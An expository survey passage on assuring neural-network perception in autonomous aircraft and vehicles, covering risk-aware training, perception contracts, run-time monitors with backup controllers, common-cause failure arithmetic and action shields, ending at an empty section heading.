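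If the network does not exist yet, developers have to guess its usual errors. To be cautious, they can replace the average cost with the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over only the worst outcomes. A parameter α sets how many outcomes to include. At α = 0.9, the average covers only the worst tenth, and at α = 0 it covers all of them.

The risk enters training in two places. One is the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

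new loss = usual loss + λρ(*s*, *ŝ* − *s*)

Here *ŝ* is the network's estimate and λ sets the weight of the risk. The usual loss pushes every error towards zero, and the added term pushes the remaining errors in the less harmful direction. For example, if a controller balances a pendulum that leans slightly to the right, an estimate that exaggerates the lean still produces a push in the correct direction, whereas an estimate that the pendulum is upright produces no push.

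The other place is the choice of training images. Corso and colleagues collect more images from states with a high weight

*w*(*s*) = max over ε of ρ(*s*, ε) − ρ(*s*, 0)

which is the difference between the worst error and no error. A state in which a crash is already unavoidable gets a low weight, because a correct reading would not help.

### Fewer collisions at the same accuracy

Corso and colleagues tested both techniques on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to detect other aircraft and climbs or descends to avoid them. The relevant error was failing to detect another aircraft. States with just enough time left to avoid a collision had the highest weights. The researchers trained three networks for each method, each on 10,000 images from a flight simulator.

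They then simulated 1,000 encounters that would all have led to a near mid-air collision if the aircraft had taken no action. Compared with ordinary training, the risk-weighted images reduced near collisions by 33%, the new loss alone reduced them slightly, and the two together reduced them by 37%.

On a separate set of images with aircraft spread evenly over the field of view, the ordinary networks detected 38% of the aircraft and the networks with both techniques detected 39%. A developer comparing them on this test would have seen almost no difference. About 78% of the ordinary networks' detections were correct, compared with 79% for the networks with both techniques, so the safer networks didn't gain their advantage by raising more false alarms.

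The 37% improvement is over a weak baseline, in straight-line and nearly head-on encounters, and Corso and colleagues do not claim a safety guarantee. They also assume that errors depend only on the present state, which limits the method's use for systems that filter their estimates over time, as a belief update does. Too much caution can also reduce the benefit. In the pendulum problem, with only 50 training images, risk-weighted data raised the average time before a fall from 152 steps to the maximum of 500 at the best value of α, but only to 273 at the worst. Corso and colleagues suspect that with a very high α, failure looks unavoidable from every state, so training does not push the network to be accurate in any of them.

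### How good is good enough?

A lower risk may still be too high. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, search for every combination of performance levels that keeps the probability of failure below a limit γ:

*I* = {η : *P*_fail(η) < γ}

In the aircraft example, η consists of the camera's field of view and two numbers that describe how the probability of detection falls with distance. The obvious method is to simulate 10,000 encounters for each of 3,528 combinations of these values, which takes about 35 million simulations.

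Their faster method, smoothing bandits, runs one simulation at a time and chooses each combination according to the results so far. It favours combinations that are probably safe or have had few runs. Similar sensors usually have similar risks, so each result also counts, with less weight, for neighbouring combinations. The method learns from the data how widely to share results, and shares them less where the risk changes quickly. It adds a combination to the safe set once the estimated probability that its risk is below the limit reaches 95%. In a pendulum problem, the method found most of the safe combinations after 500 simulations, while the exhaustive search used 4.4 million.

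Designers could use such a set to trade field of view against detection range, for instance. But the aircraft example allowed a near mid-air collision in up to 30% of encounters, so it shows how the search works, not what level of safety is acceptable. The detection curve also averages over conditions such as glare, as a confusion matrix does.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract sets a separate limit for each true state. It starts from an invariant, a set *R* of safe states that the machine would never leave if its perception were perfect. The contract *M* lists the estimates *M*(*x*) that are acceptable in each state *x*. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give two conditions, in which *h*(*x*, *e*) is the network's estimate in state *x* and surroundings *e*, *g* is the controller, and *f* gives the next state:

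- Conformance: for every *x* in *R* and every *e* in a stated range of surroundings, *h*(*x*, *e*) is in *M*(*x*).
- Correctness: for every *x* in *R* and every estimate *y* in *M*(*x*), the next state *f*(*x*, *g*(*y*)) is in *R*.

Suppose the machine starts in *R*. Its first estimate is acceptable by conformance, so the next state is also in *R* by correctness. The same argument applies at every later step, so the machine never leaves *R*. This argument does not require errors to be independent. The machine stays in *R* even after a thousand errors in the same direction, as long as each one is within the contract.

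In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers prove that a system is safe under an assumption about one component, then show separately that the component satisfies the assumption. When the component is perception, they can prove the first part, correctness, with existing tools because it involves only ordinary software and a model of the vehicle. The second part, conformance, also depends on the network, the camera and the weather, and Astorga and colleagues accept that engineers can only test it.

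In an example with invented figures, an aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline. At each step, the controller steers the aircraft back by half its estimated distance from the centreline, and wind pushes it up to 1 metre either way. When the aircraft is on the centreline, any estimate within 14 metres of the truth is acceptable. When it is 8 metres to the right, the estimate can be anything from 2 to 30 metres to the right. This allows an error of up to 22 metres to the right but only 6 metres to the left, because underestimating the distance makes the controller steer back too little.

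Astorga and colleagues derive contracts from images with known true states. A learning program proposes a logical formula that covers all the pairs of true state and estimate in the data. A verifier then looks for a pair that the formula allows but that would take the machine out of the invariant. If it finds one, the learner proposes a new formula that excludes that pair. They applied this to an electric vehicle that follows lanes and a farm robot that drives between rows of crops.

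Checking a test drive against the contract reveals more than watching for accidents does. A perception error that does no harm on a dry road might cause an accident at a higher speed or on a wet road, and the contract covers those cases too.

### Deriving the weakest requirement

Păsăreanu and colleagues derive the requirement without any images. They look for the weakest assumption, a condition that the network satisfies if and only if the complete system is safe. Any stricter condition would reject some networks that are good enough. The algorithm works as follows:

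1. Model the controller and the aircraft with a finite number of states, and check that they are safe with perfect perception.
2. Remove the network and allow any estimate at any time.
3. Mark the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far.
4. Work backwards and mark every state that leads to a marked one through the aircraft's own motion, which the network cannot prevent.
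5. Group states that the same sequence of visible events could lead to, and mark the whole group if any of them is marked.
6. Forbid every estimate that leads to a marked group.

In the smallest model of TaxiNet, the taxiing network, the aircraft has three possible positions and three headings, so there are nine possible estimates. The controller can command straight on, left or right. If the aircraft is at the right edge and pointing right, only a left turn is safe. Three of the nine estimates produce that command, and two of those are wrong about the position or the heading. At the centre, with the aircraft pointing along the line, all nine estimates are safe for the next step.

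Păsăreanu and colleagues also report TaxiNet's error rates, measured on 11,108 images. If errors in position and heading are independent, as their model assumes, combining these rates with the derived requirement shows how often TaxiNet's estimates are safe.

| True state | Safe estimates | Both readings correct | Estimate safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, along the line | 9 of 9 | 65% | 100% |
| Left edge, pointing left | 3 of 9 | 31% | 97% |
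| Right edge, pointing right | 3 of 9 | 31% | 74% |

TaxiNet is equally inaccurate at both edges, but its errors at the left edge are mostly harmless. There, it often places the aircraft at the centre, but it nearly always detects that the aircraft is pointing left, so the controller turns back anyway. At the right edge, about a quarter of its estimates would take the aircraft outside the safe limits. A developer with a limited budget should therefore collect images from the right edge.

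The method also handles finer models. With 303 possible estimates, the model of the controller and aircraft had 92,709 states, and the method derived an assumption with 301 states in 82 seconds on a laptop.

### The true state is unknown at run time

A contract compares the estimate with the true state, which is unavailable while the machine is operating. Test vehicles can carry extra instruments to measure the true state, but most vehicles in service cannot.

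Păsăreanu and colleagues respond with a second version of the assumption, which refers only to the sequence of estimates. In the smallest model it has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. It can track the aircraft by dead reckoning because the starting position is known, each estimate triggers a known command, and the modelled aircraft moves exactly as commanded. Wind also moves a real aircraft, so the check would have to consider several possible positions and forbid any estimate that is dangerous in one of them. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that an assumption based only on estimates can become so strict that no network satisfies it. Even in their model, the probability that TaxiNet violates the assumption approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, although more slowly for a more accurate version of TaxiNet.

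Miao and colleagues instead use the contract in reverse. For an estimate *y*, they find every true state that could have produced it:

*M*⁻¹(*y*) = {*x* : *y* is in *M*(*x*)}

The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these states were the true one. This approach requires a much tighter contract than the weakest one. In the 8-metre example, the weakest contract allows an estimate of 2 metres to the right when the true position is anywhere from 6 metres left to 8 metres right of the centreline, so the estimate gives very little information. If measured errors never exceed 1 metre, the same estimate means the true position is between 1 and 3 metres to the right. The proof also holds only if a command that is safe in the riskiest state is safe in all the others. This condition fails if the set includes both edges, because they require opposite commands.

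Miao and colleagues tested this in the CARLA driving simulator with a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. They learned the sets of possible states from about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54 combinations of road, weather and controller, but with neural-network perception it was safe in nine. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and those drives took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

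In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) used a similar learned set to land a quadcopter on a pad. A control algorithm without the set failed at the same task.

### Conformance rests on samples

Miao and colleagues found that in the 12 drives that remained unsafe, the true state was sometimes outside the learned set. On data not used in training, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The safety proof requires 100%, in every state and in all the stated surroundings. Experts have to decide which features of the surroundings to include.

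No amount of sampling can establish this. In an earlier paper on contracts, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues expect fully formal verification of perception models to remain challenging for the foreseeable future.

Astorga and colleagues propose extensive testing with field images and synthetic images of rare events. A contract makes such tests more informative because testers can target estimates that would be dangerous. Another option is to accept a probabilistic guarantee instead of a certain one. Geng and colleagues used conformal prediction to obtain regional error limits, which are in effect a contract that a whole run satisfies with 95% probability if new runs resemble the recorded ones.

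This objection seems to refute any claim that a contract proves a real vehicle safe. It is less damaging to using contracts to organise the evidence, because engineers can prove everything except that perception conforms to the contract, and concentrate their testing on that.

### When no network can meet the contract

A contract derived from the controller might be impossible to satisfy. If fog hides the centreline completely, no network can estimate the aircraft's position from the image, but the contract still limits the error.

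One response is to change the controller. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, all three controllers used the same networks and correction, and each began with 15 unsafe drives. The correction made all 15 safe for one controller, 12 for another and 6 for the third. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* describes how to design a controller around the errors a network makes. However, its algorithm terminates successfully when a fixed number of attempts produce no failure, which is weaker than a proof.

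Another response is to restrict the operating domain. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, look for the range of conditions, such as lighting, in which a contract holds. Their contracts use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases as the system approaches its goal, which also makes it possible to prove that an automated landing system converges on its intended path. The proof does not apply outside that range of conditions, so the aircraft needs a way to detect when conditions leave it.

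## Monitors and backup controllers

A monitor checks at run time whether another component is trustworthy, for example by detecting conditions that a safety proof does not cover. When the monitor raises an alarm, a simpler and better assured backup controller takes over.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a system that Collins Aerospace built for an aircraft that taxis by camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and so do three conventional programs. One adds up GPS velocities, one looks for the line's edges and pattern in camera images, and one adds up accelerations from inertial sensors. A selector continually picks the estimate with the highest confidence. If that estimate shows the aircraft heading too far from the centreline, the system orders it to slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the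 stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

The engineers trained a network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m. to provoke errors. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer presents this as a demonstration and gives no failure rates.

### How to arrange the parts

In the simplest design, the network's output goes straight to the rest of the system. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) compares this single-channel design with other patterns, old and new.

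| Pattern | Signal path | Failure it covers | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | Sensors to network to output | None | Every wrong or missing output |
| Active monitor | As above, but a monitor can disconnect the output or mark it invalid | Wrong outputs that the monitor recognises | Loss of the function after a disconnection |
| Backup channel | The network hands over to a backup when it detects its own failure | Missing outputs | Wrong outputs that the network does not recognise |
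| Run-time assurance (Simplex) | A monitor observes the network and switches to an assured backup | Wrong or missing outputs | Errors that the monitor misses or detects too late, and unsafe takeovers |
| Value overriding | A worst-case value replaces any estimate with high stated uncertainty | Errors that the network flags as uncertain | Confident errors |
| Function modification | A post-processor adjusts the network's outputs to add a margin | Small errors in an object's position | Missed and imaginary objects |
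| Input partitioning and selection | A selector sends each input to the network or to a conventional channel | Weaknesses found during development | Other network errors, and loss of either channel |

Run-time assurance combines the active monitor with the backup channel. The backup channel alone works poorly for neural networks because it requires the network to detect its own errors, and networks often assign high confidence to wrong outputs.

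Value overriding has the same weakness. For example, the software might replace a network's estimate of the friction between tyres and road with the value for a very slippery road when the network's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. If the network is wrong but confident, the software still uses its estimate. Some versions also tolerate more uncertainty in low-risk situations. Fenn and colleagues object that this conflicts with the aircraft design principle of keeping safety margins for unforeseen conditions.

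Function modification can be used to enlarge the rectangles that an object detector draws around objects. The designers of this method proved how much a rectangle must be enlarged to contain the whole object. The proof applies only where the original rectangle overlaps the object, so it does not cover a pedestrian whom the detector misses.

One collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft uses input partitioning, with neural networks handling some inputs and a lookup table handling those on which the networks performed poorly during development. Only one channel handles each input, so the networks need as much assurance as the whole function. The advantage of the networks here, as Fenn and colleagues point out, is that they use less memory and power than a table.

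### Why a strong wrapper may permit a weaker network

Aviation rules set a permitted failure rate per hour for component breakdowns. A design error recurs whenever the situation that triggers it does, so the rules instead require developers to work with a certain rigour and produce evidence of it. The rigour required depends on the development assurance level, which runs from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for functions with no effect on safety. These levels are standards for the development process, and software at level A does not have a measured failure rate.

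Run-time assurance puts a wrapper around the network, consisting of the monitor, the switch and the backup. An accident then requires an error in the wrapper as well as one in the network. For conventional software, current practice therefore allows a level A wrapper to contain a main function developed to level C. Fenn and colleagues give these conditions for a network:

- Developers assure the network to at least level C.
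- The monitor correctly detects every failure condition of the network, under all operating conditions.
- No failure of the network can make the monitor fail.

Engineers may be able to meet the isolation condition by separating the two components, but Fenn and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone can meet the other two conditions. In 2023, they found no agreed method for demonstrating a neural network's assurance level, so engineers could not demonstrate even level C.

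Two rules limit the relief further. First, developers can claim the reduction only once, so they cannot lower the network's level again if another system on the aircraft has already justified a reduction. Second, a monitor often needs the same preliminary image processing as the network, and if the two share that code, it counts as part of the wrapper and needs level A assurance, because an error in it could mislead the monitor.

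### The argument in four premises

The case for run-time assurance rests on four premises:

1. The monitor detects every dangerous failure of the network.
2. It does so early enough for the backup to act.
3. The cause of the network's failure does not also disable the monitor or the backup.
4. The backup keeps the machine safe from any state in which it takes over.

If all four conditions hold, no output from the network can cause an accident, so the network does not need to be verified. This is attractive because nobody knows how to verify it, but it means that the wrapper must be proved to guarantee safety on its own.

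### What a monitor can detect

The failures a monitor can detect depend first on what it measures. An operating-domain monitor compares conditions such as speed, location, weather and light with the system's design limits. It can be simple and well assured if ordinary instruments measure those conditions. But Dario, Chenevier and colleagues note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) that such monitors may miss network failures that occur within the limits.

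An out-of-distribution monitor looks for inputs unlike those in the training data. One common method uses the features that the network extracts from an image, which form a list of numbers *z*. From the training images, engineers calculate the average list μ and a matrix Σ that describes how the numbers vary together. The score for a new image is its Mahalanobis distance:

*d* = √((*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ))

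With a single feature, *d* is the number of standard deviations from the average. The monitor raises an alarm when *d* exceeds a threshold. Other methods measure the distance to the nearest training examples. Some use a second network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary images, which rebuilds unusual ones badly.

However, Dario and colleagues cite earlier work that found out-of-distribution detection to be at best a rough proxy for errors, because a network may handle some unfamiliar images well and fail on familiar ones. Suppose 500 of 10,000 frames show fog, which was absent from training, and the network gets 20% of the foggy frames and 1% of the clear frames wrong. A monitor that detects fog perfectly would raise 500 alarms, 400 of them for correct outputs. It would catch the 100 errors in foggy frames but miss the 95 in clear frames.

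Conformal prediction, which builds prediction sets from ranked calibration scores, can also set the alarm threshold. If 4 of 999 calibration images have a strangeness score at least as high as the new image's, the new image gets a *p*-value of (4 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1) = 0.005. If the alarm sounds whenever the *p*-value is 0.01 or lower, the false-alarm rate is at most 1% per image, provided conditions match the calibration data. At ten images per second, that still allows an average of one false alarm every ten seconds. Reducing it to one per hour takes about 36,000 calibration images. The method limits only false alarms, and the share of real failures it detects depends on how well the strangeness score separates them from ordinary images.

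In *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021) applied conformal prediction to a network that detects faulty thrusters on a simulated underwater vehicle. Their monitor scores each diagnosis for credibility and confidence. Credibility is low if the readings fit none of the known faults, and confidence is high if they fit only one. Engineers can raise the thresholds for accepting a diagnosis to reduce the risk of a wrong one, but the vehicle can then use fewer diagnoses.

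Out-of-model-scope monitors, the last group that Dario and colleagues distinguish, aim to detect the inputs on which a particular network will fail, whether or not those inputs are familiar. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains such a monitor on examples of people whom an object detector missed. Predicting a network's failures is the right goal for safety, but the monitor is itself a learned component. It depends on having enough examples of misses, and its training data cannot include failures that nobody has yet seen.

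### Agreement between outputs

A monitor can also compare outputs that ought to agree. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, added such checks to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and tested them in a driving simulator. Apollo detects obstacles separately by camera, lidar and radar, then merges the results. For each pair of these four outputs, three tests check whether both contain the same number of obstacles in the area that both sensors cover, whether matched obstacles are within 2.5 metres of each other, and whether matched obstacles have the same label. A probabilistic model then uses the pattern of passes and failures across all 18 tests to infer which outputs are probably wrong.

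The monitor correctly classified possible faults as present or absent with an accuracy of 93.3%. But it detected only 67% of the actual faults, and 85% of the faults it reported were real. Accuracy is higher than either figure because it also counts absent faults that the monitor correctly left out, and most possible faults are absent at any given moment.

For safety, it may be enough to know that something is wrong somewhere. On this easier problem, a rule that raises an alarm whenever any test fails was right in 89% of samples, compared with 77% for the probabilistic model, which sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm. Most of the methods detected more than 80% of faulty moments, and more than 90% of their alarms were correct. The test samples came from the same ten scenarios as the training samples, so the rates may be worse in new situations.

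Outputs should also agree over time. The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tracks objects from frame to frame. In one case, it raised an alarm because a nearby pedestrian had vanished from the network's output without leaving the area. In 100 runs under degraded conditions, the network failed its safety requirement 31 times without any internal sign of trouble, and the monitor gave a warning in 29 of these. With so few failures, a 95% confidence interval for the share it misses is about 1% to 21%. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs, which is evidence that the true rate is below 3.6% per run. At that limit, a vehicle that encountered 100 such situations a day would react needlessly three or four times.

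Tracking cannot reveal a pedestrian whom the network never detected, because no track of that person exists. If the detector misses a person in dark clothing at the pedestrian crossing in every frame, its outputs are still consistent from one frame to the next.

### Confidence in the assumptions of a proof

A monitor can instead check the assumptions of an earlier safety proof. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the example of an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline by sonar and avoids obstacles. They proved the system safe in a mathematical model, under assumptions that could fail in murky water or a strong current. Three of these always matter:

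- The vehicle is in a state that the proof covers.
- It responds to commands as the model predicts.
- Its errors in measuring the distance and direction of the pipeline stay within a bound.

If the detector reports no obstacle, the proof also requires that it has not missed one. If it does report an obstacle, the proof requires that the obstacle is real and that the measured distance to it is accurate enough. Leaving out assumptions that don't currently matter avoids needless alarms. (The paper's printed formula swaps the conditions on missed and imaginary obstacles, contrary to its own explanation.)

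Each assumption has its own monitor, which outputs the probability that the assumption holds. If four assumptions each have a probability of 0.98 and are independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.98⁴, or about 0.922. They are probably not independent, since a blurry sonar image can cause both missed obstacles and wrong distances. Under any dependence, the probability that all four hold is between 0.92, if no two assumptions fail at the same time, and 0.98, if they always fail together. A cautious engineer can use the lower limit, which is only about 0.002 below the estimate that assumes independence.

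Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues developed this into a method with error bounds in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021). They call a monitor conservative if an assumption to which it gives probability *p* holds with probability at least *p*. The definition is deliberately one-sided because overconfidence leads to missed alarms. They prove bounds on the calibration error of the combined confidence that hold when the model accounts for most safe behaviour and broken assumptions usually lead to real failures. In tests on the underwater vehicle and on Mountain Car, the combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations.

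The combined figure is useful because, unlike an out-of-distribution score, it relates directly to the safety guarantee. But it still requires a calibrated probability that the detector has missed nothing, and obtaining that probability is the hardest part of the original problem.

### Detection in time

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 33 metres to stop, plus 2 metres for every tenth of a second that the alarm takes. Engineers might suppress false alarms by requiring five suspicious frames in a row, which adds half a second, or 10 metres, at ten frames per second. Uber's test car in Tempe delayed braking for one second partly for the same reason.

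In another simulation by Antonante and colleagues, a deer crossed the road in front of a car. The radar detected the deer but the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds. The alarm then stopped while the car travelled a few metres, because the deer had left the radar's field of view and the camera and lidar detectors both missed it. A controller that resumed driving as soon as the alarm stopped would have lost some of the warning time.

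A monitor that detects fog can raise an alarm before the network makes any error, while one that detects errors can raise an alarm only after an error occurs. Early alarms are less specific, so a mild response such as slowing down suits them better than an emergency stop.

### Shared causes

A common-cause failure is a single condition that makes two supposedly separate components fail together. Suppose that perception has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any hour, and so does the monitor. If the failures are independent, both occur in the same hour once in a million hours. If a tenth of perception failures also blind the monitor, this happens about once in 10,000 hours. With *p* and *q* for the failure probabilities of perception and monitor, and β for the share of perception failures that also disable the monitor, the probability of a joint failure is

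*p* × (β + (1 − β)*q*)

| Share of perception failures that blind the monitor (β) | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 hours |
| 0.1% | 500,000 hours |
| 1% | 91,000 hours |
| 10% | 9,900 hours |

If 10% of perception failures have a cause that also disables the monitor (β = 10%), making the monitor ten times as reliable in other respects makes almost no difference. β is also hard to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1% requires about 300 perception failures, with the monitor working in every one. At one perception failure per 1,000 hours, collecting them would take 300,000 hours.

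Two components can fail together even if neither affects the other. Suppose that 1% of hours are foggy, and that a perception system and its monitor each fail in 9% of foggy hours and 0.01% of clear ones. Each then fails about once in 1,000 hours overall. If their failures are independent within each kind of weather, both fail in about 0.8% of foggy hours, or about once in 12,000 hours overall. Engineers who measured only the overall rates and assumed independence would expect a joint failure once in a million hours.

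Using different sensors helps less than one might expect. In the deer simulation, the camera and lidar detectors both missed the animal, even though they work on quite different physical signals. Both are neural networks, and perhaps neither was trained on enough examples of deer. The consistency test passed because both outputs contained the same number of obstacles.

The three position estimates in the Collins design could also fail from a shared cause. The program that detects the centreline in camera images can reset the GPS position, and the better of these two estimates becomes the starting point for the inertial one. If the program mistook a line of tar for the centreline, the error could spread to all three. Avoiding resets altogether isn't practical, because a sideways velocity error of only 0.05 metres per second produces a position error of 3 metres after a minute.

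### Taking over: a pendulum and a rover

Engineers can come closest to proving the premise about the backup. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested it on two physical machines. In both, a neural network and the safety software ran on the same chip, separated by a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines.

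One machine was a rotary pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a pole that swings freely at its end. Two angles and their rates of change make up the state *x*. The researchers calculated a region of states from which a simple conventional controller can bring the pole back to balance:

*x*ᵀ*Px* < 1

The matrix *P* makes this region an ellipsoid, which the researchers made as large as possible without including unrecoverable states. The monitor calculates *x*ᵀ*Px* every 2 milliseconds. When the value reaches 1, the monitor switches from the network to the conventional controller. It switches back only when the value has dropped below 0.1, so that the two controllers do not alternate rapidly. The monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. In one test, a strong push drove the pendulum towards instability while the network was in control. The monitor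 switched to the conventional controller, which restored the balance, and the network then resumed control.

Strictly, the monitor should switch before the state leaves the region. If the backup can recover from a tilt of up to 10 degrees and one bad command can add 3 degrees, the monitor has to switch by 7 degrees. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the state one step ahead. They left this prediction out because computing time was limited and the calculated region is smaller than the real one, and they never saw the problem in their experiments. They also tested points on the region's boundary in simulations that varied the pendulum's parameters by 5%, and found none from which the backup failed. This is good evidence for the pendulum, but as they point out, sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

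The other machine was a small rover that drove along a 20-metre course through laboratory corridors. Its network received the distances to obstacles ahead and on both sides, which the safety software had computed from lidar data. The monitor used the same distances to limit the rover's speed as obstacles came closer, first to 1.5 metres per second and then to 1 metre per second, before finally stopping it. After a stop, a person had to approve a restart. In one test, the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the monitor ordered a stop within one lidar cycle of 100 milliseconds. In another, they simulated a cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor limited the speed near the walls, and the rover reached the end without a collision.

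The side limits are weaker than the front ones because the corridor was only about 2 metres wide, and more cautious limits would have caused many false stops. Nesti and colleagues justify the smaller distances on the grounds that the network cannot command more than 1 metre per second. Safety at the sides therefore depends on the untrusted network keeping to that speed limit, which the simulated attack removed.

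These experiments provide much more evidence about switching between controllers than about perception. The pendulum's network takes four numbers as input, and the rover's takes three. The rover used its camera only to read a code marking the end of the course. Nesti and colleagues do not report detection or false-alarm rates. The rover's network and monitor also share one lidar, so both could miss an obstacle that the lidar cannot detect, such as a clean glass door.

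Stopping is always safe for the rover, but a needless stop on a runway is itself hazardous for an aircraft, so the Collins design tries to avoid it. An aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. Fenn and colleagues add that engineers must know how often the backup will be in control. A backup with limited abilities may be acceptable if it flies the aircraft for one minute a year, but not if it takes over every foggy morning.

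### When the monitor needs perception too

A monitor has to detect a pedestrian itself to flag that a network has missed one. If a simple, well-assured program could do this from camera images, engineers could use it instead of the network. Dario and colleagues note that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to deep neural networks. Many out-of-distribution monitors are themselves learned components, and assuring them to level A would be at least as hard as assuring the network. Cofer also questions whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

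The circularity is easiest to avoid where the monitor can use a different measurement. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on some fighter aircraft compares the predicted flight path with a stored map of the terrain, and takes control if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It doesn't need to recognise anything in an image. Fenn and colleagues cite this system and say there is compelling evidence that run-time assurance works well in aviation. The taxiing aircraft can similarly check its position by GPS.

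A monitor can also be given a simpler task than the main system's. A lidar monitor, for example, can check whether anything solid is in the vehicle's path without identifying it. But it may stop the car for a drifting plastic bag, and it won't slow the car for a child at the kerb who is about to run into the road. Critics of separate monitors also argue that the monitors' sensors and software will always be less capable than the main system's, and some propose monitors that share the main system's world model instead.

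For some hazards, a monitor has no simpler check available than the original perception task. A traffic light signals red by the colour or position of the lit lamp, and lidar can measure neither. Unless the light also transmits its state by radio, a monitor can detect a misread signal only by reading the lamp correctly itself.

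## Restricting actions by what the system believes

When a monitor raises an alarm, a backup controller takes over from the planner. A shield intervenes less, removing only the actions it rates as unsafe and letting the planner choose among the rest. At a pedestrian crossing that may be occupied, a monitor might switch to a program that brakes to a halt, whereas a shield would remove "drive on" and the planner could still slow down for another look, stop, or turn off before the crossing. For continuous controls such as steering and thrust, the equivalent is a safety filter, which usually changes the planner's command as little as possible.

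### Shields for a known state

If the state is known, a shield needs only a model of how the machine moves. For each state *s* and action *a*, a program calculates σ(*s*, *a*), the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within *n* steps after taking that action. The shield permits the actions whose risk is at most a chosen limit λ:

permitted actions in *s* = {*a* : σ(*s*, *a*) ≤ λ}

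σ assumes the safest possible behaviour after the first action, so the shield removes an action only if even that behaviour would not keep the system safe reliably enough.

Some earlier shields instead compared each action with the safest one available in the same state. Scarbro and colleagues point out that this gives no overall guarantee, because even the safest action may be very dangerous. If the best action has a risk of 60%, a relative rule might also permit one with a risk of 65%. A fixed limit of 5% would leave the machine with no permitted action.

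### Four rules for an uncertain state

In an example with invented figures, an aircraft on a taxiway is at the left edge, the centre or the right edge. The table gives the risk σ of each action, and the shield's limit is 5%.

| True position | Steer left | Straight on | Steer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left edge | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| Centre | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Right edge | 1% | 10% | 100% |

The belief assigns a probability of 0.1% to the left edge, 90% to the centre and 9.9% to the right edge. The network's prediction set for the latest image contains the centre and the right edge. Which actions the shield permits depends heavily on how it uses this information.

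| Rule | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| Safe in the most probable state | Left, straight, right |
| Average risk, weighted by the belief, within the limit | Left, straight |
| Safe in every state of the prediction set | Left |
| Safe in every state with non-zero belief | None |

The first rule permits a right turn, although the aircraft has a 9.9% chance of being at the right edge, where that turn takes it off the taxiway. Averaging removes the right turn, whose average risk is 11.7%, and keeps the other two actions, whose average risks are about 2% each. Averaging works like a chance constraint on a single decision. It has the same weakness as the averaging rule in aircraft collision avoidance, because σ assumes that the exact state will be known from the next step on.

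The last rule is the most cautious and needs the least information. Scarbro and colleagues cite a shield for POMDPs that requires engineers to know only which observations are possible in each state, not how likely each one is. With a neural network, however, almost any output is possible in almost any state, so the belief rarely gives any state a probability of exactly zero. A 0.1% chance of being at the left edge is then enough to block every action. An engineer could treat very small probabilities as zero, but the rule would no longer guarantee safety.

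POMDP shields have other limitations, according to Scarbro and colleagues. They require a model of how each state produces observations, which may be infeasible for a camera, and they assume the machine maintains a belief, which many real systems do not. Existing shields also aim for zero probability of failure over unlimited time. A taxiing aircraft with any constant risk per step will eventually fail, so no shield could meet that standard.

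### Conformal shielding

Scarbro and colleagues avoid modelling the camera by using the rule based on prediction sets. They build the shield in four steps:

1. Model the aircraft as if its perception were perfect, and use a probabilistic model checker to calculate σ for every state and action.
2. Keep the actions with a risk of at most λ in each state.
3. Calibrate the perception network by conformal prediction, so that its sets contain the true state with probability at least 1 − α.
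4. At run time, permit only the actions that the shield permits in every state of the current set.

Fifteen states can form 32,767 non-empty sets, and each additional state doubles the number. A larger system could calculate permitted actions only for the sets that occur.

Scarbro and colleagues aim for a local guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, a permitted action has a risk of at most λ. They have not proved it. Even if it holds, the guarantee is modest, because it covers one action and assumes that perception will be perfect and the controller will behave as safely as possible from then on.

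### The taxiing results

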